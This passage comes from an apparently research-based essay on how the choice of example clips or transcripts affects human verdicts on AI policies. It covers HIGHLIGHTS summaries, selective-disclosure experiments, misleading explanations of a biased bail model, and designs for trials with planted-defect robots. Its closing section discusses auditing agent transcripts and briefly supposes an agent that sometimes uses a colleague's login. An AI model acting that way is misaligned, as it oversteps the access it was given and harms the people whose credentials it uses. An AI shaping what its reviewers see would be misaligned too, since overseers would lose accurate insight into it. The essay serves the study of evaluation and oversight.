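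A knowledgeable reviewer who sees five failures and then 20 ordinary trips is in the same position as the people who saw the wrong names first. The opposite order is also risky, because a reviewer who stops early sees only successes. Nourani and colleagues suggest showing both right and wrong cases near the start, though they didn't test this. Several reviewers can each get a different random order, so that one unlucky opening doesn't sway them all.

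### Context, heat maps and reward charts

Most summaries show each selected state with some of what came before and after it. Amir and Amir's clips consisted mostly of lead-up, while Huber and colleagues included ten states before and ten after. Neither study compared different lengths. The right amount of context probably depends on what the reviewer has to judge, because someone looking for the cause of a failure needs a lead-up long enough to include it.

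Huber and colleagues also tested whether it helps to show which parts of the screen contributed most to a policy's choice. They added a saliency map to each clip that highlighted those parts in green. To compute the map, they started with the Q-value of an action and divided it among the neurons of each layer in turn, working backward until every pixel had a share.

The researchers split 133 people into four groups. Each person watched summaries of three Pac-Man programs with different goals, chose the better program in each pair, and picked out the objects that mattered most to each program's strategy. They scored these picks by adding points for right objects and subtracting points for wrong ones.

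| What people saw | Chose the better program | Score for picking objects |
|---|---|---|
| Likely situations | 54% | 1.5 |
| Likely situations with maps | 65% | 0.7 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips | 70% | 2.5 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips with maps | 71% | 2.6 |

The choice of states mattered more than the maps. Without maps, people who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips did significantly better on both tasks than people who saw clips of likely situations. Adding maps didn't significantly improve performance on either task. Maps may have helped people who saw likely situations choose between programs (p = 0.062), but people who saw this combination did worse at picking objects. People who saw maps with the HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips described the programs' strategies somewhat better, though this could also be due to chance (p = 0.088).

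When people explained their answers, they mentioned the maps less than a third of the time. Some found the green areas hard to follow in a moving video. Others misread them. In pilot tests, some people thought a program was good because its attention covered a large part of the screen, even though it hadn't yet learned what was important. The maps also looked much the same whichever action the researchers analyzed, so they did little to explain why the program chose one action over another.

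Reward decomposition gives a more direct answer to that question. It splits each Q-value into the parts that come from different kinds of reward:

Q(s,a) = Σ_c Q_c(s,a)

where Q_c counts only future rewards of kind c. For the delivery robot in front of the mud, the chart would contain these numbers:

| Action | From steps | From mud | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive straight on | −4 | −3 | −7 |
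| Go round | −6 | 0 | −6 |

A reviewer can work out from a clip of the detour only that the penalty for mud is at least two steps, but the chart shows that it is three.

Septon and colleagues found that such charts significantly improved people's judgments of a policy's priorities in both games. On the highway policy described earlier, people without charts got at most about a quarter of the comparisons right. With charts, people who saw important states got 55% right, and those who saw frequent states got 44%. Guessing would get about a third right, since people could choose either reward or say that the policy was indifferent. The people with charts did better even though they saw only still images, without context.

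This was an easy test for the charts because they displayed almost exactly what the question asked about, and Septon and colleagues suggest that they may have suited the task too well. The charts also require the policy to learn a separate estimate for each kind of reward during training, so you can't simply add them to a finished policy that lacks those estimates. Like HIGHLIGHTS, the charts don't reveal a danger that the policy hasn't learned about, because they show no penalty for it.

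### Putting the behavior into words

A written summary can describe a pattern that a viewer would otherwise have to piece together from several clips. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) recorded 50 runs of a policy, used fixed rules to turn every observation and action into a sentence, and had GPT-4 Turbo summarize the result. For a policy that had to find a key and unlock a door, one summary described how the policy turned toward the nearest key or door as soon as one came into view.

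Six graduate students who worked on reinforcement learning watched videos of the policies and wrote their own summaries. The generated summaries covered about 81% of the students' points. The students also checked the generated points, which earned 82% of the available marks, with half marks for partly correct ones. One summary included the statement that the policy "frequently checks for walls" in its path, which every student who checked that summary rejected.

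Admoni and colleagues then compared the text with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV videos in a study with 192 people. After watching two minutes of a policy's full runs, 75.5% said the text was better than the video for understanding its behavior. Participants also had to match a summary to one of three short videos of different policies. Their accuracy did not differ significantly between text and video for any of the three policies, though for one policy, readers of the text were significantly more confident than viewers of the video (p = 0.0008).

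Some people liked the text because they thought it explained why the policy behaved as it did. One had noticed the policy turning corners for no obvious reason and wrote that the summary explained why. But GPT-4 Turbo had only descriptions of the policy's observations, actions and rewards, with no access to its network, so any reason it gave was a guess based on the same behavior the viewer could see. A reviewer could easily mistake such a guess for a fact about the policy.

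Text is more clearly useful when the behavior is hard to see in any single clip, as with a team of robots. The summaries in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* list which robots do each task and which tasks must come before others, for the team's three most common plans. The study compared them with separate flowcharts for each robot, from which people had to work out the teamwork themselves. The 20 participants answered an average of 4.25 out of six questions correctly with the summaries and 3.1 with the flowcharts. Yet they rated the summaries significantly higher on only one of seven qualities, completeness.

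In a second study, 21 people read answers to questions such as when two robots would do a certain task. The new answers separated conditions that must hold from those that "may" be needed, while the comparison answers listed only definite conditions. People predicted the robots' behavior significantly better with the new answers, and rated those answers higher on all seven qualities even though they admitted uncertainty.

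People can also apply a description too broadly. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) gave people written descriptions of the kinds of question that a language model tends to get right or wrong. According to one description, the model did well on questions related to sociology. Before reading the descriptions, people expected the model to fail on 16 questions about moral scenarios. Afterward, they expected it to fail on only three. The paper suggests that people mistook the moral questions for sociology questions. A caption such as "handles obstacles well" could also mislead someone judging the delivery robot if she counts a flight of steps as an obstacle.

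### More confidence, hardly more accuracy

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, January 2026) is the clearest case of words raising people's confidence without improving their accuracy much. It tested explanations that a language model gives for its own answers. It did not test selected examples, so its results apply to the text shown with an example and not to how someone chose the example.

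The 28 participants saw a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted how GPT-4 would answer an altered version of the question. They did this first without GPT-4's explanation of its original answer, then with it. Hong and Roth altered the questions in seven ways, such as replacing "all" with "some" or adding a relevant fact.

With the explanations, average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, while accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. Across the seven kinds of alteration, the change in accuracy ranged from a two-point loss to a six-point gain. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people predict the model, but the overall gain was only 14 more correct predictions out of 700. Some of the added confidence may also have come from considering the same question a second time. No group did so without an explanation, so we can't tell how much.

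The crash study described earlier had a similar result, while in the HIGHLIGHTS experiments people became more accurate but no more confident. Reviewers' confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether captions or clips improve their accuracy, and so is their opinion of how helpful the captions were.

Participants' written reasons show that the explanations helped them when they stated a rule that also applied to the new question, and misled them when they included a convincing but irrelevant detail. In one case, GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. A participant inferred that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous, and changed a correct prediction to a wrong one.

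The same distinction applies to captions on clips. "The robot manages its battery carefully" sounds reassuring but doesn't help a reviewer predict what the robot will do on a new street. "The robot drove past the station at 30% battery and stopped at 31%" lets her make a prediction and check it against another clip.

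## What happens when the person choosing wants a particular verdict

A caption about battery levels helps a reviewer only if its writer wanted her to predict the robot's behavior correctly. The people choosing examples so far were mostly researchers trying to inform her, even when their methods failed. In practice, a developer who wants to sell the robot often picks the clips. A competitor who wants her to reject it would pick different ones, and either can mislead her using only genuine recordings.

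### A reel of five successes

Suppose the developer runs the delivery robot on 20 trips and shows the reviewer five successful ones. The reviewer wants to know whether the policy succeeds 90% of the time or only half the time. A policy that succeeds 90% of the time will almost certainly have at least five successes to show, but one that succeeds half the time will too, with probability 0.994, so the five examples barely help her tell the two apart. Even a policy that succeeds on one trip in four would have at least five successes 59% of the time.

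If she had instead watched five random trips and all had succeeded, the evidence would favor the better policy by 0.9⁵ / 0.5⁵, or about 19 to 1. The table shows how this ratio changes as the developer records more trips and still shows five successes.

| Trips recorded | 90% policy can fill the reel | 50% policy can fill the reel | Evidence for the better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 3% | 19 to 1 |
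| 7 | 97% | 23% | 4.3 to 1 |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 62% | 1.6 to 1 |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 99.4% | 1.006 to 1 |

The reviewer could be watching the same five clips in every row. Two spare trips are enough to cut the ratio from 19 to about 4.

Tesla made a video of this kind in 2016. It showed a Model X driving itself, and the opening text said the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. Ashok Elluswamy, the company's director of Autopilot software, later described under oath how the video was made (Reuters, 2023, *Tesla video promoting self-driving was staged, engineer testifies*). The car followed a route the team had mapped in 3D beforehand. Drivers had to take over during test runs, and one test car hit a fence while the team was trying to demonstrate self-parking. Elluswamy said the video was meant to show what Tesla could build rather than what customers could buy at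 the time. Viewers could not tell from the footage how many attempts it took or that the route was specially prepared.

### A reviewer who assumes the worst

In theory, a reviewer who is suspicious enough can force the developer to show everything. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) analyzes a salesman who can hide any piece of data about a product but can't falsify it, and a buyer who can tell when the salesman is hiding something.

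Suppose the reviewer is willing to watch all 20 trips, and she assumes that any developer who holds some back had 12 successes. A developer with 15 successes would do better to show all 20 trips, and so would anyone else with more than 12. Only developers with 12 or fewer would still hide anything, so she should lower her estimate for them. The best of those developers would then gain by showing everything, and she should lower her estimate again. This repeats until only a developer with no successes would do as well by hiding trips as by showing them all.

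Milgrom's proof is shorter. The salesman can always reveal everything, so he never accepts an estimate below the truth. A rational buyer's estimates are correct on average, so if none are too low, none can be too high.

By this reasoning, if the reviewer offered to watch all 20 trips and the developer sent only five successes, the reviewer should assume that the other 15 failed. Exactly five successes in 20 trips is more than a billion times as likely for a policy that succeeds half the time as for one that succeeds 90% of the time.

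The argument requires that the buyer can check a statement like "I have reported everything I know" and that she has time to go through all the data. Both conditions often fail for AI policies. A developer who records 200 trips and deletes 180 of them can truthfully say that the remaining 20 are all the recordings he has. Milgrom also considers a buyer who can absorb only k of the N pieces of data. The salesman then shows the k best, and the buyer assumes that everything she hasn't seen is no better than the worst item she has. But if every trip she sees is a success, the unseen trips could still be either successes or failures. Skepticism therefore works best when the reviewer can watch every trip, but a reviewer who needs a summary doesn't have time to do that.

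### When the best example beats a random one

Selected examples can still be informative if they show more than whether the policy passed or failed. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2018) compares an evaluator who sees random observations with one who sees the highest from a larger sample and knows the size of that sample. Which evaluator decides better depends on how the observations vary.

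Suppose each trip gets a score. A good policy averages two points more than an ordinary one, and each policy's scores have a standard deviation of one point. The reviewer sees one score and approves the policy if that score is above a cutoff. She sets the cutoff so that an ordinary policy has a 5% chance of passing. The table shows how often she would wrongly reject a good policy.

| How the scores vary | One random trip | Best of 20 trips |
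|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution (bell curve) | 36% | 1% |
| Exponential distribution (long upper tail) | 63% | 68% |

If scores follow a bell curve, very high scores become rare so quickly that the best of 20 trips nearly always scores a little under two points above the policy's average. Its standard deviation is only 0.53 points, so it is a more precise guide to the policy than a random trip. With an exponential distribution, a few trips score far above the rest by luck. The best of 20 then has a standard deviation of 1.26 points, which makes it a worse guide than a random trip. Di Tillio and colleagues identify a distribution between these two, called the Gumbel, for which the best trip is exactly as precise a guide as a random one. The best of 20 Gumbel scores varies as much as a single score and is higher by a fixed amount, which the reviewer can subtract.

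This assumes she knows that the trip was selected and from how many. If she sees the best of 20 trips but thinks it was picked at random, she will use the wrong cutoff, and an ordinary policy will pass 64% of the time instead of 5%. If she sets the cutoff for the best of 20 but the developer ran 200, an ordinary policy will pass 40% of the time.

Di Tillio and colleagues find that the evaluator tends to do worse when she is uncertain about the number of observations, although selection can still leave her better off than a random sample would. They add that she may want to tolerate selection because it gives the researcher a reason to collect more evidence. But when clips show only success or failure, good and bad policies have the same best result, so the developer's pick loses nearly all its value once there are enough trips to choose from.

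### Whether people allow for what they don't see

Economists have tested whether people correct for selection, mostly in laboratory games about numbers or colored urns. These studies show what people do when they know they are seeing only part of the evidence, though none of them looked at people reviewing AI.

In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) asked people to estimate the average of six numbers, each drawn at random by a computer from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. Each person saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them every remaining number on the same side of 100 as their guess, and added others only if needed to reach a minimum of three. Everyone had to pass a quiz on the procedure before starting. Someone who had guessed "above" could therefore work out that any missing number was 50, 70 or 90, and count it as 70.

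On one task, people typically saw 150 first, followed by 110, 150 and 110. Counting the two missing numbers as 70 each would give an average of 110, while averaging only the numbers on the screen would give 130. A control group of 38 people, who saw a 70 on the screen in place of each missing number, estimated 109.8 on average. The 74 people who had to think of the missing numbers themselves estimated 119.4 on average.

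Over all eight tasks, their estimates were also, on average, about halfway between the correct answer and the naive one. But across three versions of the experiment, about half of the participants used a consistent method, and 87% of those either corrected fully or ignored the missing numbers completely, rather than correcting halfway.

Enke then looked for the reason. People made much the same mistake when the computer chose the visible numbers at random, so the difficulty wasn't only reasoning about a biased selection. More complicated numbers made them ignore the missing ones more often, even when the correction was equally easy. Feedback on six practice tasks didn't help, but a simple reminder to think about the numbers they couldn't see cut the error by about half. Enke concludes that many people never thought of the missing numbers. A reviewer watching a robot in traffic has much more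 to distract her than a few numbers, so she may be even less likely to think of the trips she hasn't seen. A line next to the clips such as "15 trips not shown" would be an easy way to give her a similar reminder.

People also tend to be too generous when someone tells them nothing. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) used a simple game in which a sender with private information could disclose it or keep quiet. Senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. Many receivers were not skeptical enough about the silence unless they got repeated feedback. On average, senders accurately predicted how receivers would react, and their predictions were strongly related to how much they withheld. So Milgrom's forced disclosure can fail because receivers aren't suspicious enough and senders know it.

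*The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment most like the reel, run with 414 students. An urn was equally likely to be red or yellow and contained balls marked A, B, C or D. A's made up 45% of the balls in a red urn and 10% in a yellow one. The sender saw the urn's color and a number of balls drawn from it, then chose which balls to show the receiver, up to a limit of one or three. Senders earned more the more strongly the receiver believed that the urn was red. Both sides knew how many balls the sender had to choose from. Three A's would favor red by 91 to 1 if the sender had only three balls, but by only about 1.1 to 1 if the sender picked the best three of 50.

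When senders had no spare balls, they showed about two thirds of the balls they could have shown. With 10 or 50 balls to choose from, they filled nearly every slot and picked flattering balls. On a scale from 1 for a D or an empty slot to 4 for an A, the average score for three slots rose from 2.27 when senders had three balls to 3.54 when they had 50. A minority of senders held back their best balls when the urn was yellow, apparently because they didn't want to deceive anyone. A developer selling a product may be less reluctant to deceive than these students, who could earn at most $1.20 a round.

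Receivers became more skeptical as the number of balls increased, but they were still too optimistic in every version. They misjudged hidden evidence and selected evidence by similar amounts, but selection did more harm overall because it was much more common. Farina and colleagues conclude that requiring senders to fill every slot achieves little when senders have plenty to choose from. A rule that developers must show at least five clips would have the same weakness, since a developer with 20 trips could pick the five most favorable.

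*Everyday Econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2024) also found strong neglect of selection, in an investment game where people learned from others' results. In *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, senders could disclose two attributes instead of one. Disclosing only one did not make receivers more suspicious about the other, contrary to expectations. Similarly, a reviewer who sees five clips of fast deliveries may not wonder why none of them shows a pedestrian.

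### Accurate explanations of a bad model

An interested party can also choose among accurate descriptions of a system. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, tested this with a model that predicted whether defendants would flee or commit another crime if released on bail. They first asked 47 law students with at least some knowledge of bail decisions which facts such a model should and shouldn't use. The students unanimously ruled out race and gender. They most wanted it to use previous jail time and previous failures to appear in court.

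Lakkaraju and Bastani then deliberately built a model that used race and gender and ignored the two facts the students wanted. They wrote three simplified sets of rules to explain it, each agreeing with at least 97% of its decisions. In the main study, 41 of the students saw either the model's real rules or one of the explanations, then said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

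| What the students saw | Agreement with the model | Would deploy it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's real rules | 100% | 9% |
| Explanation with race, gender and the two desired facts | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with none of these | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with only the two desired facts | 98.2% | 88% |

An explanation can leave out race and still match the model's decisions because other facts, such as zip codes in the paper's example, are correlated with race. The same thing can happen with clips. Suppose the delivery robot stops only for people in bright clothing, and every pedestrian in the recordings happens to be wearing a bright jacket. The caption "stops for pedestrians" would fit every clip, but it would be dangerously wrong because the robot wouldn't stop for someone in a dark coat.

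Each group had only about ten students, but the gap between 9% and 88% is too large to attribute to chance. The students were warned in advance that the explanations described correlations, not causes, but this didn't protect them. The result may not fully carry over to clips. The students objected to particular words on a list, and removing those words removed the objection, but a reviewer watching a robot has no such list to check.

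Six other students could ask for different explanations, such as how the model treated defendants of different races. Only one of them trusted the model. Six people are too few to prove much, but the result makes sense. A developer can't easily leave something out if the reviewer can ask about it. The reviewer still has to think of the right question, and the answer has to come from software that the developer doesn't control.

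### Ways to limit the chooser

The simplest remedy is for an independent party to draw the examples at random. Five successes then provide the full 19-to-1 evidence. The independent party has to control the trips as well as the draw, because a random sample of recordings the developer has already filtered is still a selected sample. The people running a random procedure can also undermine it. Di Tillio and colleagues cite extensive accounts of researchers interfering with the random assignment of patients in medical trials.

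A random draw also gives up the benefits of good selection, such as the advantage HIGHLIGHTS clips had over random ones. Five random trips will usually miss a rare failure, so the reviewer may also want someone other than the developer to search for failures.

Farina and colleagues point to two laboratory experiments in economics that compare strategically selected evidence with randomly selected evidence, one by Brown and Fragiadakis and the other by Degan, Li and Xie. The second, *An experimental investigation of persuasion through selective disclosure of evidence* (2023), compared persuaders who could base their selection on private information with persuaders who had none. Participants in both experiments were playing a game about evidence, so the results can't show how much random clips would improve verdicts on an AI policy.

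A second remedy is to fix the selection rule before the developer sees what it selects. The developer and the reviewer might agree on the first five trips after nine o'clock on Monday, or on HIGHLIGHTS-DIV with particular settings. A fixed rule can keep some of the benefits of choosing important moments, but one based on the policy's own values will still miss dangers the policy hasn't learned about. If the developer secretly tries ten rules on a policy that succeeds half the time, and each rule picks five unrelated trips, there is a 27% chance that at least one rule will produce five successes. The developer also shouldn't know the rule while training the policy, or training could improve only the Monday morning trips.

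None of the experiments above tests whether fixing the rule in advance leads to better verdicts. Enke's results suggest that it may not be enough. A computer applied a fixed rule that everyone understood well enough to pass a quiz, and many people still ignored what the rule left out. Committing to a rule restricts the developer, but the reviewer may still need a reminder of what she isn't seeing.

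The third remedy is to let opposing sides choose. The developer picks five trips, and a critic with access to the same 20 recordings picks up to five failures. If the policy succeeds half the time, the critic will almost certainly find five. If it succeeds 90% of the time, the critic has only a 4% chance of finding that many, so finding five favors the 50% policy by 23 to 1. Finding fewer than five after checking all 20 favors the 90% policy by about 160 to 1, much stronger evidence than five random successes.

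This works only if the critic has few recordings to search. With recordings of 2,000 trips, the critic could find five failures of either policy, so the reviewer would again need the total counts.

Theory also gives reasons to be cautious about relying on opponents. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that when disclosing evidence is costly, adding another sender can leave the receiver worse off, because each sender may disclose less when others also provide information. *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination* (Fluet and Lanzi) models a court in which two opposed parties gather evidence and decide what to disclose. Verdicts get worse when each party can try to persuade the court that the other is withholding something, unless there are suitable safeguards. A critic could do similar damage in a review by insisting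 that the developer is hiding failures, whether or not there are any.

Farina and colleagues report that Penczynski and colleagues have studied in the laboratory how competition between senders affects the evidence they disclose. A test with people reviewing an AI policy would be quite different, since they would have to watch both sides' clips and decide whether to deploy the policy.

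## Testing whether a selection improves verdicts

Before relying on a method of choosing clips, such as HIGHLIGHTS or a critic that looks for failures, a company can test it on policies whose faults it already knows. If reviewers can't tell the good policies from the bad ones in that test, the company has little reason to trust their verdicts on a policy whose faults it doesn't know.

### A trial with known answers

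For the delivery robot, a trial could work like this:

1. Build eight robots, four good and four with a serious defect. Run each on thousands of simulated trips to confirm how it really behaves.
2. Record the same number of trips for every robot and apply each selection rule to the recordings. Make several sets of clips with each rule, all with the same running time.
3. Assign reviewers to the rules at random. Before showing any clips, ask which situations they consider important.
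4. Show each reviewer a set. Ask whether she would deploy the robot, how sure she is, and what it would do in situations the clips didn't show.
5. Compare her answers with the robot's known behavior.

Researchers can make a policy with a known flaw by stopping its training early or changing its rewards. Amitai and colleagues made their faulty car by joining two trained policies and choosing the trigger that switched from one to the other. This method gives the trial an exact right answer and lets the tester make the trigger as rare as she likes.

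Someone other than the rule's designers should choose the defects, because people who know that a rule selects for large gaps in Q-values may plant defects that produce them. The trial should also include dangers the robot doesn't recognize, such as the flight of steps, and good robots that look clumsy. Without good robots, a rule that made every robot look dangerous would get a perfect score.

### Trust can rise without better verdicts

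The table gives made-up results for three kinds of clips, with equal numbers of good and bad robots.

| Clips | Approve a good robot | Approve a bad robot | Correct verdicts | Average trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 70% | 40% | 65% | 4.3 |
| Set A | 90% | 60% | 65% | 5.4 |
| Set B | 75% | 20% | 77.5% | 4.0 |

Set A makes people trust good and bad robots alike, and it helps them tell the two apart no better than random clips do. If a study measured only trust, set A would rank first and set B last. The driving study by Huang and colleagues showed some sign of this problem, since people who saw critical states became less inclined to take control from either car.

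The share of correct verdicts can also mislead, because it depends on how many of the robots are good. If nine out of ten were good, set A would score 85% and set B only 75.5%. So it is better to count wrongful approvals and wrongful rejections separately, then weight each by the harm it does. Suppose approving a bad robot does ten times as much harm as rejecting a good one, so that a wrongful approval counts as 10 and a wrongful rejection as 1. For 100 good robots and 100 bad ones, the mistakes would add up to 430 with random clips, 610 with set A and 225 with set B.

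Confidence needs its own score. If a reviewer gives the probability c that her verdict is right, the Brier score is the average of

(c − o)²

where o is 1 if she was right and 0 if she was wrong. Lower is better. A reviewer who is always 90% sure but right only 60% of the time scores 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33. She would do better, at 0.25, by saying "50%" every time.

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) found that people's ratings of an explanation did little to predict how well they could use it to identify a program's goal (*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*). They trained four Pac-Man programs with different goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life as fast as possible. A hundred people then tried to identify the goals using four kinds of explanation, answering four questions on each, and guessing would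 get 25% right.

| Explanation | Identified the goal | Correct when "very confident" | Felt they understood (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the program in a similar situation | 53.0% | 60.3% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 35.5% | 3.01 |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% | 20.8% | 3.50 |
| Heat map | 22.5% | 24.4% | 3.23 |

People felt they understood the descriptions of the next action almost as well as the videos, but they did little better than guessing when given the descriptions. Only a fifth of the 48 answers they were most confident about were right. The videos are the closest of the four to a selected clip, so their result is encouraging. But nobody saw videos of random situations, so we can't tell from the study whether choosing a similar situation helped.

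The study also shows that people can answer correctly without understanding much. About half the time, people shown the reward forecasts recognized the program that tried to lose a life, but they did little better than guessing on the other three. Only the life-losing program had negative rewards, so people could identify it by the minus sign. In the robot trial, rain might be a similar clue if all the bad robots drove in it. Towers and colleagues also noticed that the programs sometimes acted in ways that didn't suit their goals, so the first step of the trial includes checking what each robot does.

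A reviewer can predict a policy's behavior very well and still reach the wrong verdict. She might correctly predict 99% of a robot's moves on ordinary sidewalks and still approve the robot even though it drives down steps. The trial should therefore score her predictions for ordinary and dangerous situations separately. Gyevnar and Towers also suggest recording how long people take, which is easy to measure but very noisy. They warn that people's ratings of an explanation may depend on how the question is worded and who answers it.

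### What to compare the clips with

A method can look much better than it is when compared with a poor alternative. In Amir and Amir's first experiment, the odds of a correct answer with HIGHLIGHTS were 12.09 times the odds with the first clips and 2.38 times the odds with random clips. If 80% of people were right with HIGHLIGHTS, these ratios would correspond to about 25% with the first clips and 63% with random clips. The gain would be 55 percentage points over the first clips and 17 over random clips. Since a coin toss is right 50% of the time, much of the 55-point gain would come from the first clips being misleading.

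Each baseline answers a different question:

- Random clips show whether the selection rule adds anything to seeing the policy at all. They are the best default.
- The first clips are a fair comparison if reviewers currently watch from the start until time runs out.
- A continuous recording of the same length shows whether several short clips are better than one long one. It differs from a summary in both what people see and how it is cut, so it can't isolate the effect of the rule.
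- A statistic, such as "wins 95% of games," shows whether clips are better than a score. It can't show whether the choice of clips matters.

Real reviewers usually have a score, so it makes sense to give every group the same score and vary only the clips. Playback speed, captions and the number of policies on screen should also be the same.

Some researchers choose baselines that hardly anyone would use. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) describes studies that asked people to compare a new explanation with an obviously worse one, such as one with grammatical errors.

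### How many reviewers it takes

Suppose 60% of reviewers reach the right verdict with random clips, and a new rule raises this to 75%. If each reviewer gives one verdict, the number needed in each group is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.842)², which combines the usual 5% significance level with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the gain if it is real. Here n is 7.85 × 0.4275 / 0.0225, or about 150. A rise from 60% to 65% would take almost 1,500 people per group.

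With only 20 people per group, the chance of detecting the rise to 75% is less than one in five. The observed difference would have to be around 30 points, about twice the real gain, to count as significant, so significant results from small studies tend to be overestimates.

Asking each reviewer for several verdicts reduces the number of people. If each gives m verdicts on different robots, and ρ is the correlation between one person's verdicts, each group needs about

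150 × [1 + (m − 1)ρ] / m

people. The table assumes that ρ is 0.2 and that each verdict takes half an hour.

| Verdicts per person | People per group | Verdicts per group | Hours per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 150 | 75 |
| 4 | 60 | 240 | 120 |
| 10 | 42 | 420 | 210 |

Asking each person for more verdicts reduces the number of people needed but increases the total work, because a second verdict from the same person provides less new information than a verdict from someone else. A group always needs at least 30 people. Reviewers may also get tired or get better as they go.

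A test needs fewer reviewers if each one uses both rules, because her general skill then affects both scores equally. By the same arithmetic, 30 people in total would be enough if each judged four robots with each rule. However, the clips chosen by the first rule may affect how a reviewer judges those chosen by the second. If she has just watched five crashes, she may be suspicious of a reel of ordinary trips. Half the reviewers should therefore start with each rule, and nobody should see the same robot twice. Amir and Amir had each participant judge the same three pairs of programs with all three kinds of clips, so people may have carried over what they learned about a program.

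More reviewers can't make up for having too few policies. Suppose a rule improves verdicts by 15 points on average, but the gain has a standard deviation of 15 points across policies. With three policies, the estimate of the average gain has a standard error of almost 9 points, even with a million reviewers. With 12 policies, it is about 4. Similarly, if every reviewer sees the same five clips, the trial tests those clips more than the rule that picked them. Huber and colleagues made ten different sets for their random baseline so that one lucky or unlucky draw wouldn't decide the result.

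Some recent studies of AI explanations calculated their sample size in advance. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) planned for 53 people in each of six groups, assuming a medium-sized effect. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) aimed for 50 per group, enough to detect a difference of 8.6 percentage points in a one-sided test. That was enough because each person contributed an accuracy score instead of a single right or wrong verdict. With single verdicts and a baseline of 60% correct, the same test would need about 380 people per group.

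The researchers should also decide in advance which measure they will judge the rule by. If the rule has no effect and they test ten independent measures at the 5% level, there is a 40% chance that at least one will look significant. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a checklist for reporting AI evaluations, covers this along with sample size, the smallest detectable effect and whether results are independent.

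### How good the existing evidence is

Most methods for explaining reinforcement-learning policies have never been tested in a user study. Saulières found user studies in 55 of 238 papers (23%). An earlier survey by Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) found 12 in a sample of 49 (24%). The surveys probably share many papers, but their figures don't suggest that testing has become more common. Milani and colleagues also complain that some of the studies don't fully assess whether an explanation is useful, since it isn't enough for people to believe it is.

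Explainable AI as a whole has similar problems. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers* found only 128 papers, or 0.7%, that tested their explanations on people, and some of those didn't describe the participants. *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users* (2024) cites a review of 220 user studies by Peters and colleagues. Most of the studies didn't justify their sample size, and most generalized beyond the people they tested.

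By these standards, research on selected examples is better than average. Its main experiments had objective right answers, and several compared the new method with random clips. But most had about 40 to 220 participants, split into groups or small comparisons. Many participants were crowd workers, who may judge a Pac-Man program as well as anyone but aren't the people who approve medical software. The policies mostly played games or drove on simple simulated highways, and the researchers knew which were better because they had built them to differ in quality.

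The researchers also mostly tested their own methods. Ofra Amir co-wrote the HIGHLIGHTS paper and the later studies by Huber, Septon, Amitai, Admoni and their colleagues. The results could still be right, and some were unfavorable to HIGHLIGHTS. But HIGHLIGHTS did well in 2018, when it was the new method, and usually did worse than the new method in later studies that used it as the baseline. The later methods may be better. Researchers may also present a new method more carefully than an old one, or choose tasks that suit it. An independent team could find out by testing several methods on policies that none of the methods' inventors chose.

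The study by Huber and colleagues comes closest to a replication, and it again found that HIGHLIGHTS-DIV beat random clips. It used a different version of Pac-Man, different policies and a modified algorithm, which suggests that the result isn't limited to one setup. But it shared an author with the original study. No independent study appears to have repeated any of the main experiments with the same policies and clips.

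### Nobody seems to have tested this on transcript reviewers

There also appears to be no published experiment in which professional reviewers of language-model transcripts saw different selections of transcripts and gave verdicts that researchers could mark right or wrong. AI companies may have run such tests internally.

To review transcripts for *CAVEAT* (2026), which tests agents that shop online, researchers drew 200 runs at random. One researcher labeled them all, and a second checked the labels. Random selection makes these runs representative, but the second researcher could see the first one's labels, so their agreement isn't independent evidence.

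In *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (2026), two people independently reviewed 150 failed runs by an agent based on GPT-5.4, after an automatic check had removed runs in which the task itself seemed broken. They found that 148 were valid tests and traced 143 to a mistake by the agent. This is good evidence that most of the failures that passed the check were real. But the reviewers saw none of the rejected runs, so the audit can't show how many broken tasks the check catches or how many real failures it discards. Neither project tested whether a different selection would have changed reviewers' conclusions.

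A proper test is feasible because, as Kaur points out, laboratories already build models with known problems. They could ask reviewers to judge a sound coding agent and one that sometimes uses a colleague's login. Some reviewers would see random excerpts from the transcripts, and others would see the excerpts that a judge model scored as most concerning, which is closer to current practice. Everyone should get the same reading time rather than the same number of transcripts, because half an hour at 250 words a minute covers only 7,500 words.

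The hardest part would be finding defects that resemble real ones. If researchers plant a defect by training an agent on obvious misconduct, the agent may misbehave so openly that any selection would expose the defect. They could make the misconduct rarer or subtler, but then they would need many more runs to confirm how often it occurs. They could also use older agents whose faults were discovered after release, provided the reviewers hadn't heard about those faults.
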